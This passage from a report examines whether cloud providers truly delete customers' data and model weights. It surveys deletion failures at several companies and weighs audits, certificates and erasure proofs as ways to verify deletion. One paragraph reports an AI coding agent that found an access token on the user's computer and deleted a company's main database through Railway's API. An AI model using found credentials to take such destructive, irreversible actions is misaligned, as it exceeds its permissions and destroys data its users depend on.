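AWS may not have broken its standard terms, which set no deadline for finishing a deletion. The phrase "content or metadata" also covers anything from a complete file to a label.

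### Copies that delete requests didn't reach

According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, stores each spoken request as an audio recording and a written transcript. The US government alleged that until mid-2019, when a user deleted a recording, Amazon removed the audio but kept the transcript in a separate data store and could still use it to improve the product. The complaint also alleges that the transcript disappeared from the user's screen, so Amazon seemed to have deleted both.

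The complaint describes a longer failure with location data from the Alexa app. Amazon kept copies in secondary storage that users' delete requests didn't reach. It discovered the problem in February 2018 and wrongly considered it fixed in October. It found the mistake in April 2019 and took corrective action that September, 19 months after first discovering the problem. Amazon then found further deletion errors on five occasions, the last in early 2022. According to the FTC, it never told the users, who had no way to find out.

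The FTC's proposed order fined Amazon $25 million and barred it from creating or improving products with data that users had asked it to delete, according to EPIC's *FTC announces $25 million fine against Amazon for kids' privacy violations*. Alexa is a consumer service, separate from the storage that AWS rents to labs. The closest parallel for a lab is a model that a cloud provider hosts for the provider's own customers, because a request to delete the original files could leave the provider's converted copies in place.

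AT&T gave customer data to a cloud vendor that made personalized videos. The contract required the vendor to return or destroy the data once the vendor no longer needed it. AT&T regularly reviewed the vendor between 2016 and 2020 and concluded that it was complying. In January 2023, thieves stole data on 8.9 million AT&T customers from the vendor, including records it should have deleted in 2017 or 2018. AT&T settled with the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for $13 million in September 2024, according to CyberScoop's *AT&T agrees to $13 million fine for third-party cloud breach*.

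The FCC held AT&T responsible for the vendor's failure. The settlement requires AT&T to keep a better inventory of the data it shares and to assess at least 20 percent of its vendors each year, according to Dempsey's *Cybersecurity and the cloud*. At that minimum rate, AT&T would take five years to assess them all, about as long as this vendor had kept the records it should have deleted.

Blackbaud, which sells fundraising and administrative software, also kept old data, which a hacker later stole. The hacker broke into its network in early 2020 and went undetected for three months, according to the FTC (2024), which finalized an order against the company in May 2024. The news site The Record reports that Blackbaud had kept consumers' data for years longer than it needed to, and that its unencrypted backup files included records from former customers. If Blackbaud had encrypted each customer's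 backups under a separate key, it could have made a departing customer's backups unreadable by destroying that key.

### Footage that Google recovered from a doorbell camera

Nancy Guthrie, 84, went missing from her Arizona home on February 1, 2026, and the Google Nest camera at her front door was gone. She had no paid subscription, and on the free plan Google should have deleted the video within three to six hours, according to CBS News' *Cybersecurity experts explain how surveillance footage of Nancy Guthrie's home was recovered*. NPR's *How the FBI might have gotten inaccessible camera footage* reports that the county sheriff said newer data had overwritten the video.

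On February 10, the FBI released footage of a masked person at the door. Its director said investigators had recovered the video from "residual data located in backend systems". Fortune (2026) cites a CNN analyst's report that Google itself recovered the data.

Google told CBS News that it was helping the investigation and couldn't say more, so outside experts had to guess how it had recovered the footage. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert, said that a system like this marks video for deletion but might not delete the files for days, and overwrites them only when it needs the space. Google describes a very similar process for its cloud. Patrick Jackson, a former NSA data researcher, suggested that Google might deliberately keep video for longer when a camera detects tampering. If Stamos is right, Google could probably have recovered recent footage from many other free accounts too, but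 under Jackson's explanation it could have done so only for cameras that had detected tampering.

A lab's storage bucket has different terms from a doorbell camera, and Google may destroy the encryption keys for a deleted checkpoint. Until Google destroys the keys or overwrites the data, a similar recovery might be possible.

### An AWS account that support described as terminated

In *AWS deleted my 10-year account and all data without warning* (Seuros, 2025), Abdelkader Boudih, a software engineer who blogs as Seuros, describes how he lost the AWS account he had held for ten years. On July 10, 2025, AWS gave him five days to verify it. The form expired before he completed it, and AWS sent a new one on July 20. He returned it with his identity documents, which AWS rejected as unreadable, and he lost the account on July 23. He asked several times whether his data still existed. On July 29,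 support replied that because he hadn't completed the verification in time, "the resources on the account were terminated".

An AWS employee, Tarus Balog, read the post and took the case to senior managers. He wasn't optimistic, because he couldn't imagine AWS telling a customer his data was gone if it wasn't. By August 6, AWS had restored the account. Boudih reports in *AWS Restored My Account* that his virtual machines had only been stopped, which at AWS normally leaves their disks intact. AWS had terminated his database, but a snapshot dated July 19 remained. He still lost several weeks of work, partly because some encryption keys weren't synchronized.

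The support message Boudih quotes doesn't include the date when AWS terminated the account's resources. If AWS did so on July 23, when he lost the account, a database snapshot from July 19 is unsurprising. Boudih, however, treats the snapshot as proof that AWS was still backing up the database four days after it claimed to have terminated everything, on July 15. The virtual machines are better evidence, since they still existed a week after support said AWS had terminated the resources. Either support was wrong or AWS can restore terminated machines, and Boudih presents the second possibility only as a theory.

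Boudih also repeats an unnamed insider's claim that an AWS developer mistyped a test command and accidentally deleted inactive accounts, though he says he can't prove it. AWS denied that a system error or accident was to blame. It said it had warned him in advance and suspended the account because he had failed the required verification, according to Windows Central's *AWS Data Crisis* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *AWS user's data returned* notes that AWS didn't explain the rapid termination that appeared to follow the suspension.

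In a more detailed explanation, Balog told Boudih that another customer had been paying Boudih's bills, which linked the two accounts, and that AWS's systems acted against both when that customer stopped paying. AWS began an internal review to prevent a repeat.

### Railway's recovered databases

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS was a customer of Railway, a smaller cloud company that hosts databases and applications for software developers. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer and sent the delete command to Railway's programming interface. Customers had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through Railway's website, but one made through the programming interface ran immediately "with no way to undo it", according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails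 fix that*, on Railway's blog.

The backups also seemed to have disappeared. More than 30 hours later, Railway couldn't say whether it could recover anything, according to the AI Incident Database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had restored the data by April 27.

Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, regardless of the customer's backup settings. He doesn't say whether Railway used them in this case. If PocketOS had sent the same command to erase confidential data, it would have had good reason to think the data was gone. Railway now makes every deletion reversible for 48 hours and delays deleting the backups too.

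The customer mycal2 describes a Railway support case in *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*. Railway's staff at first wrongly implied that the backups held the customer's missing records. The records had been deleted before Railway made the oldest backup, so every backup was empty. The staff apologized and rebuilt the records from the deleted data. Postgres, the database software, normally leaves deleted rows in its files until a cleanup process frees the space, which may be how they did it.

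Railway also depends on a larger provider. On May 20, 2026, Google Cloud took it offline by blocking its account, according to an introduction later added to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). If a lab rented storage through a company whose account was blocked, the lab's weights could stay on the larger provider's drives while neither the lab nor the company could delete them.

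### UniSuper's deleted private cloud

In May 2024, Google Cloud accidentally deleted a large part of the computer systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the error to early 2023, when Google staff left one field blank in an internal tool while setting up a private cloud, a group of machines reserved for UniSuper. The system filled in a default term of one year, which nobody knew about, and automatically deleted the private cloud when the year ended.

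Google normally warns customers before carrying out a deletion they have requested. UniSuper hadn't requested this deletion, so it got no warning. Google Cloud lists soft deletion among its usual safeguards but doesn't explain why that safeguard failed to prevent the loss.

UniSuper's private cloud ran across two zones, and the deletion removed it from both. UniSuper's backups in Google's Cloud Storage were in the same region but survived because the deletion didn't affect that separate service. Google Cloud says these backups and another company's backup software were instrumental in the recovery.

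UniSuper (2024) published an earlier joint statement with Google that differs from Google's report on two points. It says the deletion affected two "geographies", whereas the report describes two zones in one region, and it credits backups held with another service provider. Both accounts of the backups could be true if the fund kept more than one set. UniSuper now refers readers to Google's report for clarification.

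UniSuper planned to start restoring member services on May 9, initially with account balances from April 29, according to iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024). It had fully restored them by May 15, according to IT Brew's *Google Cloud accidentally deletes Australian customer's account* (2024). Google retired the internal tool, corrected the automatic deletion and checked its other customers' private clouds for the same fault.

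### How the errors came to light

| Case | What happened to the data | Time before the error became known outside the company | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and AWS | Some remained | Unknown | Apple noticed unusual activity |
| Alexa location data | Some remained | Up to about five years | A government complaint |
| AT&T's vendor | Some remained | About four to six years | A theft |
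| Blackbaud | Some remained | Years | A theft |
| Google Nest | At least some remained | About nine days | A criminal investigation |
| Boudih and AWS | Most remained | About a week after support's message | The customer's public complaint |
| PocketOS and Railway | All of it remained | Three days | The customer's request for recovery |
| UniSuper and Google | Google deleted a private cloud too early | Probably almost at once | An outage |

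Customers quickly notice when data they need disappears, but they may learn of a leftover copy only after a theft or an investigation. Publicized cases therefore probably understate how often companies keep data too long. A provider's silence is also weak evidence that a deletion worked, since Amazon allegedly found its Alexa deletion errors several times without telling users.

Boudih, PocketOS and the Arizona sheriff wanted the data back, so they kept asking after the first discouraging answer. A lab that wanted its model weights erased would have welcomed that answer and might not have asked again.

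### Why the cases don't give a failure rate

These few cases come from an enormous number of deletions, and nobody has published how many of the rest failed. Even the Apple figures allow very different rates, because the number of items in the accounts isn't public. If each of the 2,200 accounts had held 10 items, AWS would have missed

2,000 ÷ 22,000 ≈ 9 percent.

With 1,000 items in each account, it would have missed about 0.09 percent.

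The kind of failure also matters. Suppose a lab splits each of the 360 checkpoints from the hypothetical 90-day training run into 10,000 files, and the provider fails to delete one file in a million at random. The expected number of leftover files is

360 × 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 3.6,

each holding about 1.4 gigabytes. Those files would contain only small pieces of a model. If the provider instead kept a second copy in a system that delete requests didn't reach, as Amazon allegedly did with Alexa's location data, all 360 checkpoints could survive complete.

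## What a lab can check after it deletes

A lab can confirm that its own account no longer gives access to a checkpoint and that the recovery period has passed. Beyond that, it has to rely on the provider's word, supported by yearly audits of its procedures. No test can prove that the provider has no copy left. Some techniques can prove narrower claims, for example that one device's memory holds nothing except new random data.

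### Signals that reach the customer

The table follows a checkpoint in a Google bucket, encrypted under the lab's own key.

| Signal | What the lab learns | Last stage it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the delete request | Google has accepted the request | Deletion request |
| File listing | Whether the bucket holds a live copy, or a soft-deleted one if the lab asks for those too | Soft deletion |
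| Access logs and notifications | Who deleted the file, and whether anyone restored it | Soft deletion |
| Bill and storage metrics | How much soft-deleted data remains | Soft deletion |
| Key status | Whether anyone can still restore the key | Logical deletion, for the key only |
| None | When Google has overwritten the data or retired the backups | |

Soft-deleted files can still exist when a Google Cloud listing is empty, because Google leaves them out unless the customer asks for them. The bill is a more reliable check, since Google charges for these files until their recovery period ends. Amazon also charges for old versions of files, so an unexpectedly large S3 bill can mean that a cleanup script has been adding delete markers without deleting the old versions.

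A lab can also look up when a deleted bucket's recovery period ends. Google Cloud's *Use soft-deleted buckets* calls this the "hard delete time", and it can't be earlier than the latest hard delete time of the files inside. If somebody restores a file before then, Cloud Storage can send the lab the same notification it sends for a new upload. A lab that has finished with a bucket could treat any such notification as an alarm.

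According to Google Cloud, its storage metrics have a separate category for multipart uploads, in which software sends a large file in pieces. If a machine crashes while saving a checkpoint, some pieces may stay in the bucket without ever becoming a file, so the lab should check that the total for this category is also zero.

The key status covers the latest stage, but Google defines it in two ways. Google Cloud says on one page that a "destroyed" key is gone from all the key service's active systems, and on another only that its removal from them has started. The status doesn't change when the last copies disappear, up to 45 days later.

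With the default settings, Google stops billing the lab for the soft-deleted checkpoint after day 7, but the contract gives Google until day 187 to finish deleting it. During those 180 days, the lab gets no further information about the data.

### No notice when deletion finishes

In their main deletion guides, Google, Amazon and Microsoft don't say that they notify customers when garbage collection or backup expiry has finished for a particular file. When a customer deletes a whole project, Google's products send acknowledgements, but Google Cloud describes these as internal signals and doesn't mention passing them on to customers.

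A report for each file might also be hard to produce. In a system like Amazon's ShardStore, the background task identifies a deleted chunk by checking that the index no longer refers to it. By then, there may be nothing linking the chunk to its original file, so the provider would have to keep extra records just to tell the customer that the chunk was gone.

Providers may not have to report a missed deletion, either. In its data processing addendum, Google Cloud promises to notify customers of a "Data Incident", which it defines as a breach of its security that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of customer data, or to unauthorized access. Microsoft (2025) uses nearly the same definition, as does AWS in its terms for the European Sovereign Cloud. A checkpoint that stays unopened in a backup for an extra year doesn't clearly fit any of these definitions.

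A lab could test a provider by deleting a worthless file, waiting until the provider's deadline had passed, and then asking support to recover it. If support recovered the file, the lab would know that the provider's deletion process had failed. A refusal would prove very little, because support staff can be wrong, as they probably were in Abdelkader Boudih's case.

### How often Facebook's deletion code was wrong

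Only a company's own staff can measure how often its deletion code fails, and few companies publish the results. Facebook did so in *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos et al., 2020), which describes software that checks whether the company's products delete everything they should.

When a user deletes a photo, Facebook also has to delete records linked to it, such as likes and tags. Its programmers define each type of link and decide what should happen when a record at one end is deleted. If they forget, the link stays in the database and may reveal something about the deleted record.

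Between April and July 2019, programmers at Instagram could still create some types of link without setting a deletion rule. Forty programmers created 70 new types and forgot to handle deletion for 56 (80 percent).

DELF makes programmers choose a deletion rule before they can store any data, and this helped a great deal. An expert reviewed 334 rules written over four days in June 2019 and found eight mistakes, so 97.6 percent were right. Some mistakes would have kept data that Facebook should have deleted, and others would have deleted data it should have kept. Facebook was adding new data types so quickly that even this error rate meant about two wrong rules a day.

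DELF also scans stored data for links to records that no longer exist. In about a year starting in May 2018, DELF found 3,266 cases in which programmers had forgotten to handle deletion. One involved Facebook Dating, which reused an older mailbox feature. The old deletion code didn't recognize the new type of account, so Facebook would have kept private messages after users closed their accounts. DELF caught the error before the product launched.

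The automatic checks missed some errors. On a sample of 4,000 types of link, when DELF made a prediction, it matched the programmers' rules 95 percent of the time. But DELF identified only 61 percent of the links where deleting one record should also delete the other.

These figures count types of link, so they don't mean that 80 percent of Instagram's deletions failed. A social network's records also link to each other much more than files in a storage bucket do. The Dating error is the most relevant to a cloud provider, which could make the same mistake when it adds a new cache or backup system to an old storage service. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues also assumed that programmers were honest, so DELF doesn't protect against an employee who keeps a copy on purpose.

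Facebook's limits resemble Google's. It aims to finish each deletion within 90 days, after which the data may stay in backups for up to 90 more. Facebook encrypts its recovery logs with a key that it changes daily and holds only in memory, so that it can keep the logs for exactly 90 days. It chose this method because the databases that store the logs make their own backups.

DELF records when each deletion starts and finishes, and engineers investigate any that stall. A cloud provider with similar records could give customers a completion date, at least for logical deletion.

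### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 auditors test

Cloud customers usually get their evidence from outside auditors. For a SOC 2 report, an auditor examines the provider's controls, meaning the procedures and software settings that are supposed to keep data safe. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. The more useful Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually six to twelve months. The auditor interviews staff, inspects settings and records, checks a sample of cases and lists any exceptions.

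Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the rules on disposing of confidential information belong to a separate category, confidentiality, which a provider can leave out. A lab should therefore check that the report includes confidentiality and look for the tests that relate to deletion.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate means an auditor found that the provider's management system met the standard. The 2022 edition includes a control on deleting information that is no longer needed, but it doesn't set a deadline for deleting it.

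Google promises to maintain an ISO 27001 certificate and to update its SOC 2 report at least yearly, but only for services on a published list. A lab has to check the list for each service that has held its weights.

Neither kind of audit can show much about one checkpoint. Suppose 1 percent of a provider's deletions fail at random and the auditor tests 25. The chance that all 25 pass is

0.99^25 ≈ 78 percent,

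so the auditor would probably find nothing wrong. The sample would also be very unlikely to include the lab's own files. If the provider carried out a billion deletions that year, of which 360 were the lab's checkpoints, the chance would be about

25 × 360 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.000009, or 1 in 110,000.

Auditors often test an automated control only once or a few times, reasoning that software treats every case alike. This works well for finding a deletion process that is switched off or badly designed, but less well for finding unusual cases, such as a system that delete requests don't reach. In published reports about Apple's closed AWS accounts, it was Apple that raised the alarm, not an auditor.

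### When a customer can send its own auditor

A lab that wants more than a report may have no right to an inspection. Under section 7.5 of its addendum, Google allows an inspection only if privacy law requires it. Otherwise, the customer can audit Google by reading the certificates and SOC reports.

| | Google | Microsoft, April 2025 terms | AWS European Sovereign Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the customer can ask for its own audit | When privacy law requires it | When the existing reports can't reasonably meet the customer's requirements under data protection law | The customer exercises its right by instructing AWS to carry out AWS's usual audit |
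| Who does the work | The customer or an independent auditor | An independent, accredited firm | An outside auditor that AWS chooses |
| Who pays | The customer pays its own auditor, and Google may charge for its reasonable costs | The customer, including for Microsoft's time | AWS |

These conditions are hard to meet for model weights, which may not count as personal data. A lab that also uses Google to store its users' conversations would have a better case for an inspection. The clause lets the auditor check Google's compliance with the whole addendum, including the 180-day limit for all customer data. Google would probably reply that the law only requires it to allow an inspection of how it handles the personal data, and the two companies have to agree on the scope in advance.

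Google can reject an auditor that it reasonably considers unqualified, not independent, a competitor or otherwise clearly unsuitable. The customer must then choose another auditor or do the audit itself. As worded, this right to object covers only auditors the customer appoints, so Google couldn't use it to exclude a lab's own staff, even if the lab competes with Google, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Google could still insist on strict confidentiality controls.

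Microsoft's terms go further in some ways. They require Microsoft to open its subprocessors' relevant systems and facilities as well as its own, and to promptly fix any material failure the audit finds. The auditor can't see other customers' data, which could be a problem when many customers' files are on the same drives. Microsoft has since published a November 2026 edition of the addendum, so a lab should check whether these terms have changed.

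AWS gives the customer the least say over audits. If a customer of the European Sovereign Cloud wants a different audit and AWS refuses, the customer's remedy is to end the contract. The audit clause covers only personal data. A lab on AWS's ordinary cloud has a separate agreement and would need to check its wording.

Even an auditor who gets inside the data center will depend heavily on the provider's records. The auditor could ask for every log entry about one checkpoint, but a copy that the provider has lost track of wouldn't be in the logs.

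### What a certificate of deletion attests

A certificate of deletion is a signed statement that someone carried out a deletion procedure. For a physical drive, it typically gives the serial number, the method, the date and the name of the person responsible. For cloud storage, it may only name the account and state that the provider has deleted the contents.

Certificates of drive destruction are hard to connect to a particular model. Google spreads a checkpoint over many drives, and the lab doesn't know which ones. Even with a certificate for every drive Google destroyed that year, the lab wouldn't know whether any of them had held part of its checkpoint.

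European privacy rules sometimes entitle a customer to a certificate of deletion. AWS's *Standard Contractual Clauses* supplement its data processing addendum with the EU's model terms for transferring personal data abroad. Clause 8.5 of those terms requires a company that handles personal data for another to delete or return it when the service ends, and to certify any deletion. The clause doesn't cover weights that aren't personal data, or checkpoints the lab deletes while the contract continues.

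A certificate is most useful as legal evidence. It records a date, gives the signer a reason to check first, and can support the lab in a dispute if a copy turns up later. But the signer can vouch only for copies the provider knows about. In October 2018, for example, Amazon wrongly believed it had fixed a problem with deleting Alexa users' location data, so a certificate signed in good faith that month could have been false.

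### Why no test can prove that no copy exists

If the provider could have copied the weights before the test without the lab noticing, the lab cannot verify deletion by sending the provider questions that only a system without the weights could answer correctly.

Suppose an honest provider deletes the checkpoint, which leaves its storage system in some state s. The lab then sends a question q, and the system calculates an answer that depends on the question and its state:

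answer = f(q, s).

A dishonest provider can copy the checkpoint to a disconnected drive, then delete the original exactly as an honest provider would. Both providers' systems end up in state s, so they give the same response to every query. The dishonest provider will therefore always pass any test that an honest one always passes. Running more queries doesn't help, and neither does timing the responses, because the disconnected drive doesn't slow the system down.

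The same reasoning applies to an honest provider with a forgotten backup. Its storage system would pass the test, and its staff would believe the result.

The argument holds only if the provider had a usable copy of the weights and could copy them unobserved. If the lab encrypts a checkpoint before uploading it, the provider has no usable copy until the lab decrypts the weights on the provider's accelerators. Other methods are meant to prevent or detect copying or, more modestly, to prove something about a single device.

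### Filling a device's memory with random data

Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed proofs of secure erasure in 2010 as a way to remove malicious software from small devices before an update. *ASSURED* (2018) summarizes the method. Applied to a rented machine, it would work like this:

1. The lab generates as much random data as the machine's memory can hold.
2. It sends the data, and the machine writes it over everything in its memory.
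3. The lab asks for the data back and compares it with the original.

Random data can't be compressed, so a machine that returns all of it has no room for anything else. If the machine secretly keeps k bits of old data, it has to discard about k random bits and guess them later. Its chance of guessing correctly is

1 in 2^k.

For just 16 bytes, or 128 bits, that is 1 in 3.4 × 10^38.

For a machine with 30 terabytes of local storage and a connection that carries 10 gigabytes a second, sending the data would take

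30,000 GB ÷ 10 GB per second = 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes.

Reading it back at the same speed would take another 50 minutes. The lab would have to fill the drives, main memory and accelerator memory at the same time, because otherwise the machine could move the weights from one to another.

Sending random data from outside to a cluster of ten thousand such machines would take about 35 days, because they would need 300 petabytes over a shared link of 100 gigabytes a second. The lab could instead send each machine a short seed from which to generate the data, but the machine could then keep only the seed and regenerate the data when asked. Some later protocols address this with a calculation that a device can finish in time only if it uses nearly all its memory.

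The lab also has to know exactly how much memory the machine has. This is difficult with flash drives, whose hidden spare blocks could hold all the 16-bit weights of the hypothetical trillion-parameter model. The method works better for accelerator memory, whose capacity is easier to establish.

*ASSURED* also notes that the method works only when the tester communicates directly with the device. On a rented cloud, the lab's messages pass through the provider's network, so another computer could store the random data and answer in the machine's place. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) tries to make the method work without complete isolation. Most research on these proofs still concerns very small devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), for example, builds on work about sensors and simple internet-connected devices, which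 have a tiny fraction of a server's memory.

Even if all these problems were solved, the lab would know only that one machine was clean, not whether the weights had been copied elsewhere before the test.

### Quantum certified deletion

The argument about copying does not apply to unknown quantum states, because nobody can copy them. In 2020 Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam used this fact to design an encryption method that lets a recipient prove it has given up the chance to read a message.

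The sender stores random bits in quantum particles, using setting A or B for each particle and keeping the choice secret. Measuring a particle in the same setting reveals its bit, while measuring it in the other gives a random result and destroys the bit. The particles in setting A hold the information needed to decrypt the message, and those in setting B serve as checks.

To delete the message, the recipient measures every particle in setting B and sends back the results. The sender compares those for the check particles with its own record. If they match, the recipient has almost certainly destroyed the information in the other particles, and couldn't read the message even if it later learned the sender's secrets. A recipient that measured every particle in setting A to keep the message would have to guess each check bit. With 128 checks, its chance of passing would again be 1 in 3.4 ×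 10^38.

The method doesn't apply to ordinary drives, which store bits that anyone with access can copy. It would need quantum memory that could preserve the particles for as long as the provider stored the checkpoint. Storing only a 32-byte encryption key this way would take far fewer particles, but the provider's machines would still have to read the key to use the model. They would then have an ordinary copy of the key and the weights, which no certificate could cover.

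### Attestation and recording a cluster's traffic

The lab's remaining option is to set up checks before the weights arrive. If its key manager releases the key only after a hardware attestation, and the attested software cannot save or send the weights, the lab has evidence that they never left the machine in readable form. An attestation made only after deletion is much weaker, because it describes only the machine's current state. Both kinds are vulnerable to the physical attack that Chuang and colleagues demonstrated.

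Researchers have also begun to study how countries could check each other's compliance with agreements on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) addresses this problem for large-scale training and use. The two sides trust each other even less than a lab and its provider do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record the traffic entering and leaving an AI cluster, so that both sides could check it later. It also lists other proposals, including chips that monitor an accelerator's memory traffic and tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators.

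These proposals monitor or protect the hardware instead of wiping it, which suits the copying problem better. If a gateway had recorded every connection since before the weights arrived, a 2-terabyte transfer to an unknown destination should appear in the record. The gateway is still only a schematic design, and it wouldn't detect a technician who carried a drive out of the building.
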